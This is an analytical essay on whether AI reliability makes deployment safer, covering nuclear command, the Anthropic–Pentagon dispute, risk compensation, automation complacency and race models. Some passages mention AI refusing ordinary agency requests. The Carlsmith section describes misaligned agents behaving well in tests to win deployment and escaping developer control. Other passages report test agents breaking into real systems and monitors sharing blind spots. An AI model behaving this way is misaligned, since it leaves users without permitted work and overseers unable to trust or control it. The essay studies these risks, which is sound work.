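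| Practises with it for two years before relying on it | 2.5% | 0.05 |
| Relies on it at once, and replaces it with a new model every year | 10% | 0.50 |

Waiting only postpones the break-in period unless the state uses the time to practise. The third row is optimistic, because it assumes that exercises teach as much as real crises. A real enemy would try to deceive the adviser in ways that the exercises' designers had not imagined. Serious nuclear crises also happen much less often than once a year, so states can't gain much experience from them.

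The bottom row is a particular problem for language models. Developers can't update them like ordinary software, and have to train a new model to replace the old one. Some experience would carry over, such as the staff's habit of checking certain kinds of advice. But an armed force that always wants the latest model may never get far into the break-in period.

Refusing AI forever could also carry a risk, because, as Geist and Lohn point out, an adviser that had proved itself could make war less likely by reducing human error. Their evidence is the judgement of experts, who filled about 50 workshop places and often disagreed, rather than a record of past accidents. The idea of a break-in period is therefore more useful as a warning about timing than as a measure of risk.

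### A rival that may not wait

Nuclear deterrence depends on each side's ability to strike back after an attack. States put missiles on submarines and mobile launchers because these are hard to find. An AI system that could track them all would let its owner threaten a first strike, which would put the other side under great pressure in a crisis.

According to Geist and Lohn, a rival only has to believe that the system might work for it to have this effect, and a nearly effective capability could be more dangerous than one that already works. A likely reason is that a rival who expects the system to work soon has a motive to act first.

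Unreliability can therefore preserve stability, but only if the other side knows about it. Some AI researchers at the workshops thought states could always fool the tracking systems, for instance by disguising their launchers. If both sides were confident of that, neither would need to fear a first strike. But if a state tried to reassure a rival by demonstrating its system's failures, it would also teach the rival how to defeat the system.

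Russia's behaviour suggests how dangerous such fears can be. In 2015 Russian television revealed plans for a nuclear-powered underwater drone, now called Poseidon, that would carry a huge nuclear warhead to the American coast. It would have to steer itself for much of the way, because communicating underwater is difficult. Geist and Lohn interpret it as a response to Russian fears that American targeting and missile defences could prevent retaliation. They also think such fears led Russia to invest in the Sarmat, a missile whose silo would probably not survive a first strike. Russia's leaders might have to launch it during an attack, with little time to check whether the warning was real.

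Missile defence worried Russia long before recent advances in AI, so AI is at most part of the explanation. Still, the example supports SIPRI's warning that pursuing a technology can do damage before the technology works. Russia feared its rival's unproven systems and responded by developing Poseidon, an autonomous nuclear weapon. In February 2024 President Putin said that Poseidon's tests were nearly complete.

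A state that expects its rival to go ahead may decide not to wait for its own systems to mature. Suppose that fielding an immature system now carries a 3% chance of catastrophe but would prevent the rival from gaining an advantage that the state considers a third as bad. The state will then field the system if it thinks the rival would have more than a 9% chance of gaining that advantage if it waited.

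Intelligence about a secret weapons programme is rarely good enough to tell 6% from 15%, so the decision may depend on how suspicious the leaders are. Like the capable laggard in Stafford and colleagues' game, a state can knowingly risk disaster because it is more afraid of losing. SIPRI's 2020 study recommends that nuclear powers tell one another more about their AI programmes, work together on basic safety problems and agree on limits to AI in nuclear forces. These measures would help most where each side overestimates the other's progress, and less if the rival really was about to go ahead.

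### Leaders' own reasons to keep control

AI's unreliability may matter little to the decision to launch nuclear weapons, because leaders want to keep that decision for themselves. Geist and Lohn report that neither American nor Soviet officials were inclined to give it to computers during the Cold War. Officials jealously guarded their authority, and they saw that automatic retaliation would not solve their most difficult problems, such as managing a crisis without letting it escalate. A leader who wants to threaten, bargain and back down needs to be able to change course.

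These reasons don't depend on unreliability. A president might refuse to let a machine start a war even if it never made a mistake. This kind of restraint should therefore last as AI improves, whereas Hicks's objection to immature language models would disappear once they matured.

The Soviet Union came closest to an exception. Late in the Cold War, its leaders feared that an American strike would kill them before they could order a response. They reportedly considered a system, nicknamed the Dead Hand, that would launch the surviving missiles automatically if it couldn't contact the leadership. They seem to have chosen Perimetr instead, which would pass launch authority to commanders in the field, so a person would still decide.

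This case supports the view that leaders resist full automation even under severe pressure. Soviet leaders considered the Dead Hand because they felt vulnerable, not because they trusted computers. If AI makes it easier to find and destroy an enemy's leaders and missiles, more governments may feel vulnerable too.

Promises to keep people in charge are common but incomplete. In June 2025 SIPRI reported that just over half of the nine nuclear-armed states had explicitly said they intended to maintain human control over decisions to use nuclear weapons. The same paper explains how AI could raise the risk of nuclear war even if every state kept such a promise:

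- AI that speeds up conventional operations can leave leaders less time to think.
- A recommendation from a system that can't explain itself may bias a leader towards acting.
- Some equipment serves both nuclear and conventional forces. American early-warning satellites detect both kinds of attack, so a state that used AI to hack them in a conventional war might appear to be preparing a nuclear strike.
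- Autonomous weapons that can hunt submarines or missile launchers may threaten an enemy's ability to retaliate, even if they carry no nuclear weapons.

Adoption can be fast in these areas. In 2024 the US Navy and the Pentagon's Defense Innovation Unit announced a system for detecting underwater threats that combined commercial machine learning with existing underwater drones and took only a year to develop. A rival may worry that such a system could find its nuclear submarines, even if the navy using it considers it ordinary surveillance.

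The argument from leaders' self-interest is convincing about who will give the order to launch, but much weaker about what information and how much time they will have. *Will artificial intelligence undermine nuclear stability?* (Lohn and Geist, 2018) likewise warns that AI could make nuclear war more likely even if it never controls the weapons.

### Anthropic's refusal

A company can also try to restrain an army by refusing to supply it. US defence and intelligence agencies had used Claude since 2024, under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In autumn 2025 the Department of Defense, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two prohibitions.

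Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave unreliability as a reason for the restriction on weapons. In *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* (2026), he wrote that frontier models were "simply not reliable enough" to power fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without human involvement. He supported the partly autonomous weapons that Ukraine uses and thought fully autonomous ones might one day be critical to national defence. He said Anthropic had offered to work with the department to make the systems more reliable, but the department had not accepted.

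The objection to surveillance was mostly about civil liberties, so better AI would not remove it. Anthropic also worried about reliability, because Claude might collect more information about Americans than its user intended.

On 24 February 2026 the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, gave Anthropic three days to accept the department's terms. He threatened to declare the company a supply chain risk, which would exclude it from defence work, or to use the Defense Production Act to make it provide Claude without the restrictions. Anthropic refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products, giving the Pentagon and some others six months to make the transition. On 3 March Hegseth formally designated the company a supply chain risk.

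### The department's reasons

The department's main argument, made by Hegseth, was that elected leaders and the armed forces should decide how to fight, within the law, and that no supplier should have a veto. Fox News quotes a Pentagon spokesman as saying in February that the department had no interest in mass surveillance of Americans, which is illegal, or in autonomous weapons that operate without human involvement. On this account, the two sides disagreed more about who should decide how the military used Claude than about the uses themselves.

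The department also argued that Anthropic's control over Claude made the model undependable in war. Emil Michael, the under secretary who negotiated with Anthropic, gave several reasons:

- Anthropic could disable Claude or change its behaviour during an operation, and new versions might perform worse.
- In a meeting in December 2025, Anthropic had suggested that the department would have to call it in real time to get an exception to one of its restrictions.
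- An Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a sensitive operation abroad, which made Michael doubt that the software would keep working when the military needed it. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) notes that media reports connected this to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January.
- Anthropic had become increasingly hostile in the press while the negotiations were still going on.

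Claude had also refused some requests from the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention in 2025, when the agency was using the ordinary commercial version. Thayer (2026), who writes from outside government, supports the department in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court's Ruling*, arguing that a supplier's control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations.

Anthropic disputed much of this. It said that it couldn't access, change or shut down a model once the military had deployed it, and that Amodei had told the department he had no objection to Claude's use in the operation abroad. It had also worked with the disease agency to fix the refusals.

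Anthropic feared a weapon that would attack when it shouldn't, while the department feared a defence system that wouldn't respond when it should. An army has to guard against both errors, because a missile defence system that responds too late may let a missile hit a city, and one that fires too readily may shoot down an airliner. The department therefore saw Claude's unreliability as a reason to change supplier rather than to use less AI.

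### Two courts on the same risk

Anthropic sued in two courts because Hegseth had used two laws. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California found in August that the government had illegally punished the company for its criticism. Her *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) records that the government had stopped relying on the claim that Anthropic had a back door into deployed models, and had conceded that Claude was no riskier than any other "black box" AI model. Lin thought the government's behaviour was hard to reconcile with a real fear of sabotage. Michael had emailed Amodei on 4 March, a day after the designation, that they were "very close" to a deal, and officials later discussed working with Anthropic on Mythos.

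On 25 September, the federal appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold the designation under the other law. That law covers a wider range of risks, and the court held that a supplier can be a risk without a bad motive. The majority accepted that Anthropic might have no off switch for Claude, but reasoned that the company shapes every new version in training and that the department can't keep using old versions forever. MeriTalk's *DC Circuit Upholds Pentagon's Anthropic Supply Chain Risk Designation* quotes the majority's concern that a critical defence system might "fail to engage".

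The appeals court was right that a supplier can change a model's behaviour through training. The department and its cloud providers test each new version before they approve it, but tests can miss rare failures. This problem applies to every supplier of language models, so it can't by itself explain why the department excluded only one. The difference was that the department distrusted that supplier. At a hearing in May, two of the judges had suggested that AI's unpredictability and the government's distrust of the supplier might together be reason enough for the exclusion, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* (2026).

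On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, and the government opposed the request on 18 November, as Foretek (2026) reports in *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*. As of 20 November, the court had not decided. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing was likely.

### What the refusal changed

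Anthropic's refusal did little to reduce the military's use of AI. Hegseth had told the company that he had many other suppliers who had never raised the same concerns. Within hours of the break, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement reportedly included a "safety layer", which Amodei dismissed in a memo to his staff as "safety theater". Amodei leads a competitor, so his opinion is weak evidence about how well the safeguards work.

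A month after Trump's order to stop using Claude, the Pentagon was still using it in its bombing campaign in Iran, according to The Week's *Judge sides with Anthropic in Pentagon AI fight*. Claude was too deeply embedded in military systems to remove quickly. This is a form of the lock-in that Acemoglu and Lensman describe, and it would make it just as hard to stop using a model that turned out to have a dangerous flaw.

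This does not mean that another company's model now selects and attacks targets by itself. People will stay involved in such decisions if the Pentagon keeps to its stated policy. But that restraint now depends on the department, which can change its policy, rather than on a term in Anthropic's contract.

The dispute may also discourage other companies from refusing, because a company that thinks its model is too unreliable for a weapon now has a strong financial reason not to say so. Anthropic says the designation has cost it billions of dollars in lost business, according to Defense News' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026). Judge Karen Henderson, who dissented from the appeals court's ruling, warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the government's demands or risk the same treatment.

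Anthropic's position had wider support than its rivals' behaviour suggests. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's docket for *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* lists supporting briefs from former service secretaries and retired senior officers, and from OpenAI and Google employees acting in a personal capacity. Only a few companies can build frontier models, so the Pentagon would find a shared refusal much harder to get around than Anthropic's was. The government might then try to compel the companies under the Defense Production Act, as Hegseth had threatened to do with Anthropic.

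## Does making AI more reliable make it safer?

Making AI more reliable makes each use safer, but it also removes a reason to restrict its use. Customers or armed forces that restrict an AI system because it makes mistakes will probably relax the restrictions as the mistakes become rarer. Amodei's offer to help the Pentagon make AI more reliable is an example. More reliable models would have made an autonomous weapon less likely to attack the wrong target, but would also have removed Anthropic's main objection to building one.

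### When a lower failure rate means more harm

Suppose a company halves the failure rate of its AI agent, and customers respond by using the agent three times as much. By the three-factor formula (uses × chance of failure × severity), expected harm rises by half (3 × 0.5 = 1.5). Total harm falls only if

**growth in uses × growth in severity < reduction in the failure rate**

where each term is a multiple. For example, cutting the failure rate to a tenth is a tenfold reduction, so harm falls as long as uses times severity grows less than tenfold.

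| Change | Uses | Failure rate | Cost of a failure | Expected harm |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 1,000 | 2% | $100 | $2,000 |
| Half the failures, same use | 1,000 | 1% | $100 | $1,000 |
| Half the failures, three times the use | 3,000 | 1% | $100 | $3,000 |
| Half the failures, 1.5 times the use, on work where a failure costs twice as much | 1,500 | 1% | $200 | $3,000 |
| A tenth of the failures, three times the use, on work where a failure costs twice as much | 3,000 | 0.2% | $200 | $1,200 |

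The fourth row may be the most realistic for AI agents. Firms mostly respond to unreliability by limiting what an agent is allowed to do, so a more reliable agent is likely to get both more work and more important work.

The effect of fixing an immature system also depends on whether careless deployers had taken over the work that careful deployers gave up. In the hypothetical example in *What is immature AI, and why might its flaws affect safety in two opposite ways?*, an immature system caused 13,600 failures when careful deployers cut their use by 80%. Fixing the system brings them back, which adds 720,000 uses and raises total failures slightly, to 14,000. But if careless deployers had taken over half of the abandoned work, the same fix would cut failures from 49,600 to 14,000, because the work would return to people who supervise it.

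### Why people take back some of the safety

In 1975 the economist Sam Peltzman argued that American drivers had largely offset improvements in car safety by driving more dangerously. Many later studies found little or no such risk compensation in other settings, but the evidence for it is stronger in NASCAR, the American stock-car racing series. A likely reason is that going a little faster can win a race but saves a commuter only a minute or two.

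A simple economic model with one AI developer shows when compensation is large. The developer chooses C, a measure of how capable its AI is and how widely it deploys it. S is the amount of safety work behind the AI. The chance of avoiding a catastrophe is e^(−C/S), so more capability lowers it and more safety work raises it. The developer gets nothing if there is a catastrophe and C + k if there isn't, where k is how much better it considers life without the AI than the catastrophe. It therefore maximises

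**e^(−C/S) × (C + k)**

which is highest at C = S − k, or at C = 0 if S is less than k. The table assumes that k is 1 and that capability beyond 3 would bring the developer no further benefit.

| Safety work (S) | Capability the developer chooses (C) | Chance of catastrophe |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0% |
| 1.5 | 0.5 | 28% |
| 2 | 1 | 39% |
| 4 | 3 | 53% |
| 10 | 3 | 26% |
| 30 | 3 | 10% |

With little safety work, the AI is too dangerous to deploy, so nobody gets hurt. More safety work makes deployment worthwhile, which raises the risk. Once the developer has all the capability it wants, further safety work lowers the risk.

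Air travel followed a similar pattern. If aeroplanes still crashed as often as the Wright brothers' first ones did, hardly anyone would fly and few people would die in crashes. Deaths in airliner crashes peaked in the early 1970s and are now much lower, even though airlines carry about ten times as many passengers as they did then.

Safety work backfires in the model when two conditions hold. The developer must prefer having no AI to a catastrophe, as most developers surely do, and fear of a catastrophe must be keeping it well below the capability it would otherwise choose. A developer that is already going as fast as it can won't speed up when its systems become safer, so safety work reduces the risk.

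Until recently, safety concerns did not seem to hold developers back much. In 2026 they sometimes did, as when Anthropic withheld Claude Mythos. Safeguards made a model of the same class safer to use, which let Anthropic release it. They also led to far more people using the model, which is how risk compensation works. Total risk may still not have risen, because the safeguards blocked the most dangerous uses.

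Compensation also takes time. A developer needs months to build a more capable model after a safety advance, and risk is lower in the meantime. That delay makes compensation hard to measure, since a safety technique that will later affect deployment may at first appear to have no effect.

Greater capability can also make developers more careful. Redwood Research's *Efficient tradeoffs and the safety-usefulness tradeoff model* argues that if each further gain in capability is worth less to a developer than the last, a more capable developer will spend more on safety. But it says the effect is likely to be weaker in practice, because companies lose their advantages as staff and ideas move between them.

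### Safety improvements in a race

Competition usually strengthens risk compensation. The safety-performance tradeoff model, by Robert Trager and four colleagues, describes companies that compete to build a new technology. For each level of safety, there is a maximum level of performance a company can achieve, and accepting more risk allows better performance. Modeling Cooperation, a research group that built an interactive version with Trager, explains what a safety breakthrough does in the model:

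1. Every company could keep its performance the same and become safer.
2. Each company can also now improve its performance at a lower cost in safety, which would help it beat its rivals.
3. The companies move to riskier systems, and this can use up the whole benefit of the breakthrough.

The process stops at what Modeling Cooperation calls the performance boundary, where further gains in performance are too expensive to be practical. Safety research is most certain to help the least careful companies, because they are already at this boundary and a breakthrough makes them safer. Companies that have been somewhat careful are further from it, and a small breakthrough may only encourage them to take more risk.

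In the model, a safety breakthrough can even leave the world in more danger than before. But Modeling Cooperation warns that this requires two restrictive assumptions: that the breakthrough helps at every level of performance, and that a particular mathematical formula determines who wins. It considers this outcome highly unlikely in practice.

*Safety Not Guaranteed* shows a full reversal in a different model, the game in which two states can deploy a risky technology or wait until they understand it better. The next table uses the settings from the paper's low-enmity example. In that example, one state is ahead, and a state that could build a stronger version of the technology runs a 5% risk of disaster if it uses a weaker one. The last column follows from the rules of the game.

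| Risk each time a state uses its most powerful version | What the states do | Chance that the race ends in disaster |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | both wait; if the laggard catches up, both use a weaker version | 4% |
| 18% | the leader uses a weaker version and the laggard waits; if the laggard catches up, both use their most powerful version | 9% |
| 16% | both use their most powerful version from the start | 17% |
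| 10% | the same | 11% |
| 5% | the same | 5% |

Reducing the risk of the most powerful version from 25% to 16% makes a disaster about four times as likely, because both states stop holding back. Below about 17%, neither state holds back at all, so reducing the risk further makes a disaster less likely. But the race is still slightly more dangerous at 5% than at 25%.

Greater enmity never makes a race safer, but it does make safety improvements more likely to help. States that hate losing will use their most powerful version even when it is very risky, so making it safer changes their behaviour less. The table shows sudden jumps partly because states in the game have only a few versions to choose from. With more choices, they would probably increase their risks more gradually.

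Stafford and colleagues apply the result to autonomous weapons. Major powers have held back from fielding fully autonomous weapons, partly for fear that they would kill civilians or escalate a crisis by accident. A modest improvement in safety might persuade governments to field them while large risks remain. Researchers might therefore do better to wait until they can make such a weapon much safer before sharing their results, or to work on a less powerful version that governments could use instead.

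### Systems that seem good enough to deploy

Carlsmith worries more about misaligned agents that behave well enough to attract users than about ones that are too erratic to be useful. He expects developers to struggle to sell a cleaning robot if they can't stop it from hurting pets. An agent that performs well in every test is much harder to resist, even if it would seek power under conditions the tests didn't cover.

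He compares such agents to a new breed of chimpanzee that is smarter than people. The chimps would design vaccines and win elections for anyone who gave them enough food and entertainment, but would take power if they saw a chance. In a pandemic, someone would surely use them. Anyone who refused to use them would lose elections and business to those who did.

A misaligned agent that understood its situation would also have a reason to perform well in tests, because deployment would give it more influence. Training could then remove the visible failures without changing the goals behind them. For example, penalising a model for lying might teach it to avoid only the lies that people can detect. If so, users would find the model more reliable and have less warning of its real aims.

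This is a reason not to treat reliability as evidence of alignment, but it doesn't show that unreliable agents are safe. The test agents that broke into real systems in 2026 were capable, and nobody had intended to deploy them outside the tests. Carlsmith also allows that a capable system could do serious harm before deployment by escaping its developer's control.

### Did better training speed up the spread of chatbots?

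Early language models often continued a user's question instead of answering it. Reinforcement learning from human feedback (training on people's ratings) made them much easier to use. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI reported in *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (2022) that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of GPT-3, although GPT-3 was more than 100 times as large.

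OpenAI released ChatGPT later that year, and competitors soon followed. Sterri and Skjelbred say in *Automation and Its Discontents* that this training and other alignment techniques were arguably crucial to making AI reliably useful, and so to its commercial success. If so, a safety technique helped speed up deployment across the industry.

The timing supports this, since GPT-3 had been available to developers since 2020 and had caused far less excitement. But ChatGPT was also free and had a simple chat interface, so the training doesn't fully explain the difference. Paul Christiano, one of the method's inventors, argued in 2023 that simpler training on examples of good answers would have worked nearly as well. He also thought that keeping chatbots awkward would have led people to underestimate AI for longer and caused a more abrupt change later.

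The training probably did make chatbots spread sooner, but Christiano's point suggests that avoiding it would have delayed their spread only briefly. It also taught models to refuse some dangerous requests, so without it, fewer people would have used chatbots, but the chatbots would have been less cautious.

### When people stop checking

The failure rate in the three-factor formula is that of the whole system, including the people who check the AI. If they check less carefully as the AI improves, that rate may not fall.

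In *Performance Consequences of Automation-Induced "Complacency"*, Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) tested how well people catch faults that automation misses. People with no flying experience steered a simulated aircraft and managed its fuel while an automated system monitored the engines, and they had to step in when it missed a fault. They caught about 82% of the missed faults when the system's reliability kept changing, but only about 33% when it was constant. Average reliability made little difference. The problem disappeared when monitoring the engines was their only task.

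If an AI agent had the same effect, making it more consistent could cancel out the benefit of a large reduction in its errors. Suppose an erratic agent makes mistakes on 10% of tasks and its user catches 82% of them, so 1.8% of tasks go wrong. If the user of a consistent agent catches only 33% of its mistakes, that agent must make mistakes on less than about 2.7% of tasks for fewer tasks to go wrong.

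Experts can also trust a system too much. In *Automation Bias in Mammography* (2023), Dratsch and colleagues had 27 radiologists assess 50 breast scans with suggestions that supposedly came from an AI system. Some of the suggestions were deliberately wrong.

| Radiologists | Correct when the suggestion was right | Correct when the suggestion was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 80% | 20% |
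| Moderately experienced | 81% | 25% |
| Very experienced | 82% | 46% |

Experience helped, but even the very experienced radiologists were wrong more often than right when the suggestion misled them.

Dell'Acqua's *Falling Asleep at the Wheel* (2022) provides the most direct evidence that a better AI can produce a worse result. In this experiment, 181 professional recruiters assessed job applications with help from AIs of different quality. Recruiters with the better AI spent less time on the applications and judged them less accurately than recruiters with the worse one, who knew that their AI was often wrong and kept thinking for themselves.

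These experiments were short, and none involved an agent that works alone for hours. But they show that human review is weaker protection than it appears, which matters because most organisations rely on it to make unreliable agents acceptable. The distracted Uber operator is a real example of human oversight failing.

Organisations can counter complacency by giving reviewers fewer other tasks, as the 1993 experiment suggests, or by planting errors to keep them alert. Software checks don't depend on human attention, so a bank's automatic block on large payments works just as well when its agent becomes more reliable.

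### The climber who is bound to fall

Three philosophers have gone further and argued that safety work on AI may be harmful in general. Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne, in *AI Safety*, a 2024 paper subtitled "A Climb to Armageddon?", ask readers to imagine a climber who will certainly fall. Chalk would improve her grip, but she would only get higher before falling and hurt herself more. Someone who knew this should keep the chalk from her while she is still near the ground. Their argument about AI has four premises:

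1. AI will eventually cause a disaster, which they suggest defining as an event that kills at least 10,000 people.
2. The more powerful AI is at the time of its first disaster, the worse the outcome is likely to be.
3. Safety work postpones the first disaster, so AI will probably be more powerful when it comes.
4. People shouldn't do things that they expect to make the world worse.

If all four premises are true, people shouldn't do this kind of safety work. Cappelen and colleagues present this as a puzzle, since most readers will reject the conclusion and must then decide which premise is false. They exempt precautions such as sterilising surgical instruments, which don't make the instruments more dangerous later.

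A numerical example shows how much the argument depends on its first premise. Suppose an AI disaster would cause 1 unit of damage if it happened this year, and 20% more for each year later it happened.

| Chance of a first disaster each year | Chance that it ever happens | Expected damage |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 100% | 1.25 |
| 25% | 100% | 2.5 |
| 25% in the first year, then halving every year | 42% | 0.5 |

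Halving the annual risk once and then holding it constant doubles the expected damage, as the argument predicts. But if safety keeps improving fast enough, the disaster may never happen.

Cappelen and colleagues call this response optimism and give three reasons to doubt it. Every safety measure depends on fallible people or devices, which limits how reliable it can be. Near-perfect safety also requires great precision, but damage can be done without any. And even if safety measures usually keep up with AI's power, they may occasionally fall behind, and one lapse could be enough to cause a catastrophe.

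These are good reasons to doubt that the risk will reach zero, but the first premise requires disaster to be practically certain. A small annual risk makes disaster practically certain only over a very long time. A civilisation that lasts another 1,000 years before an AI disaster has gained a great deal, even if the disaster is then larger.

Another response, which Cappelen and colleagues call holism, is to look beyond the first disaster. People might learn more from a larger one, or AI's benefits might outweigh the harm. They answer that the same argument applies to each later disaster, and that the benefits are highly speculative. They concede, though, that the size of the first disaster can be a misleading measure. If safety work prevents a small accident and changes nothing else, the first accident to happen will be larger, even though fewer people die in total.

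The last response is mitigation, which means limiting the damage from a failure instead of preventing it. They see the same limits here, and add that repairing damage can be harder than preventing it. But they accept that some measures both prevent failures and limit the damage, like handholds that make a climb easier and also let a falling climber catch herself. Similarly, an AI agent with read-only access may be less likely to fail badly and can do less damage when it does.

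An important objection is that the argument overlooks pausing AI development. For Yudkowsky and others who expect disaster, the main safety measure is to stop building more powerful AI, which is like persuading the climber to come down. The third premise does not hold for a pause, because AI would stay less powerful. Cappelen and colleagues do mention bans on some research and limits on hardware, but as possible consequences of their argument. The argument is therefore best understood as a case against safety work that makes further development easier. It supports Carlsmith's capability restraint more than it supports leaving AI unsafe.

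### Do accidents bring useful warnings?

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne give a related reason to worry about preventing accidents. In their example, safety technology stops an AI system from destroying a small city. Nobody is alarmed, so development continues. Some years later, a more powerful system gets past the same technology and destroys humanity. If the first system had destroyed the city, governments might have banned the research in time.

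They think an accident is most likely to lead to a ban if it is large, if AI clearly caused it, and if a small change to the system would not have prevented it. A near miss might be enough. They point to airships after the Hindenburg disaster and to American nuclear power after the meltdown at Three Mile Island in 1979, which injured nobody.

The nuclear example is weaker than it looks, because American utilities had begun cancelling reactors for financial reasons before 1979, and two new reactors at an existing plant in Georgia started operating in 2023 and 2024. Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne also acknowledge that cars kill over a million people a year without anyone banning them.

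They recommend accident leveraging, which means preparing to turn an accident into support for a ban. This strategy also affects their view of regulation. Licensing prevents more accidents than liability does, so supporters of accident leveraging have some reason to prefer liability.

Sterri and Skjelbred agree that a ban may be necessary but raise several objections:

- It is doubtful that anyone may make serious accidents more likely for the sake of a ban that might never come or might not be needed.
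- Companies that profit from AI can describe a small accident as a technical fault that they have fixed, while a very large one may come too late.
- There may be no warning at all, if dangerous systems behave well until they are powerful enough to succeed.
- People who did nothing to prevent an accident will have little credibility when they demand a ban afterwards.

Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne answer the ethical objection by saying that they don't propose causing accidents, or allowing them in the morally relevant sense. They want people to put more effort into making good use of the accidents that happen anyway. This makes the proposal much more acceptable, but it also removes most of its conflict with safety work, because people can try to prevent every accident and still prepare for the ones they fail to prevent.

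The stronger claim, that preventing an accident can be a mistake, depends on changes in risk too small to measure. An accident that killed 10,000 people would save lives on average if it lowered the risk of human extinction by more than about one in 800,000 (10,000 ÷ 8 billion). No one even knows whether an accident would lower or raise that risk, because it might also make governments more secretive or more afraid of falling behind.

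Events in 2026 fit the objection about technical faults. After their test agents broke into real systems, OpenAI and Anthropic paused some training for weeks, added monitoring and carried on. The incidents led to better controls, so warnings can be useful even when they are far too small to cause a ban.

### The case for reliability

The simplest reason to make AI more reliable is that people already use it widely and would benefit immediately from fewer failures. Any extra risk from wider use would come later, if at all.

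*The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) argues that standard safety engineering, including testing, staged releases and several layers of protection, should greatly reduce accidents if developers apply it properly. Developers have often worked as if they were making consumer software, where failures are merely inconvenient. Much of safety engineering limits the damage from a failure, so it can help even if people use AI more.

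The accounting changes if AI replaces something more dangerous. Each use then adds the harm that AI does and removes the harm that people would have done:

**change in harm = uses × (harm per use of AI − harm per use of the alternative)**

Once AI is safer than the alternative, wider use reduces total harm. By Waymo's own figures, its cars have had about 841 fewer injury crashes than human drivers would have had over the same distance. If they drove three times as far in place of human drivers, they would prevent about 2,500. So becoming less cautious about such a system is not necessarily a mistake. The danger is greatest when a system is good enough that people are tempted to use it but still worse than what it replaces.

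Reliable AI would also help people supervise other AI. Suppose a company's agents take a million actions a day, of which ten are dangerous, and a monitoring model catches nine of those. If it also flags 1% of the harmless actions, staff get about 10,000 false alarms a day and will soon ignore the alerts. If it flags only 0.001% of them, staff get about 10 false alarms a day, and nearly half of all alerts are real.

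Developers who hope to use AI for much of their alignment research also need it to be dependable first. When GPT-6 Astra mistook a fault in its own experiment for a finding, Epoch lost a little time, but a similar mistake in a test for dangerous behaviour could lead a developer to release a model that it should have withheld.

Making AI more reliable does not remove the blind spots that a monitor shares with the AI it watches. Such blind spots made Anthropic's supervising agent a poor check on its AI shopkeeper. A consistent monitor with a blind spot will miss the same kind of danger every time. A reliable research assistant would not help much either if it were misaligned, since it could mislead people more convincingly.

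Some improvements weaken people's caution less than others. People are tempted to stop checking an agent that makes fewer mistakes but gives no sign of when it is wrong. If the agent also flags the work it is likely to have got wrong, they can check that part. Reviewing only the least certain tenth of its work would take far less time than reviewing all of it, and might catch most of the errors. In the Princeton study, newer models were better than older ones at distinguishing their right answers from their wrong ones on only one of the two benchmarks.

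## Under what conditions is caution favoured?

Competing companies have a reason to slow down together if a disaster would ruin all of them. Whether they do depends on how likely the disaster is, how much they earn by going faster, and whether each can see what the others are doing. Three models from 2026 make these conditions more precise, and the AI industry's calls since July to slow down are an early test of them.

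### Two firms and a rising safety threshold

In many earlier race models, each side chooses its level of safety once. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the economists Drew Fudenberg and Andrew Koh, two firms can change speed at any time and respond to each other:

1. Each firm chooses how fast to improve its AI, from 0 (a pause) to 1 (racing).
2. A safety threshold rises at a steady rate g, between 0 and 1. It marks the most capable AI that people can handle safely, much like Carlsmith's safety range. A firm at the threshold can stay there by developing at speed g, which is pacing.
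3. When either firm's AI passes the threshold, both firms face a risk of disaster. The hazard rate can grow as the more capable firm gets further past the threshold.
4. A disaster ends both firms' profits permanently. Until then, a firm's own capability raises its profit at rate α, and its rival's capability lowers it at a smaller rate, β.

The arithmetic is simplest if the hazard rate has the same value, λ, everywhere above the threshold. When both firms race, their profits grow at a rate of α − β. When both pace, profits grow at only g(α − β), but there is no risk of disaster. If r is the discount rate, the two outcomes are worth these multiples of a firm's current annual profit:

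**value of pacing together = 1 ÷ (r − g(α − β))**

**value of racing together = 1 ÷ (r − (α − β) + λ)**

Pacing together is therefore worth at least as much as racing together when

**λ ≥ (1 − g)(α − β)**

The left side is the risk the firms avoid by pacing, and the right side is the growth they give up.

If g is 0.6, α is 0.3, β is 0.1 and r is 0.25, the cutoff is 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.08, or roughly an 8% chance of disaster per year. Pacing is then worth 7.7 times current profit, while racing is worth 10 times if the hazard rate is 0.05 and 6.7 times if it is 0.10.

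This compares what the firms get if they act together, which doesn't by itself show that selfish firms would pace. Two firms can both prefer restraint and still race if each would gain by breaking the agreement. Pacing can last in this model because each firm sees the other's capability and can respond at once. If one firm starts racing, its rival soon does too, so the first firm gets the value of racing together, which is lower than the value of pacing whenever λ is above 0.08. Pacing is then an equilibrium, meaning neither firm can gain by changing its behaviour alone.

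Racing can be an equilibrium at the same hazard rate. A leading firm that slows down alone gives up growth of (1 − g)α, or 0.12 in the example, because its rival keeps improving. If the hazard rate is below that amount, a firm that expects its rival to race will race too.

| Hazard rate | Value of pacing together | Value of racing together | Possible equilibrium |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 7.7 | 10 | only racing |
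| 0.10 | 7.7 | 6.7 | racing or pacing |
| 0.15 | 7.7 | 5.0 | only pacing |

Between 0.08 and 0.12, the outcome depends on what each firm expects the other to do. Better communication could move them from racing to pacing, even if the technology and the profits stayed the same.

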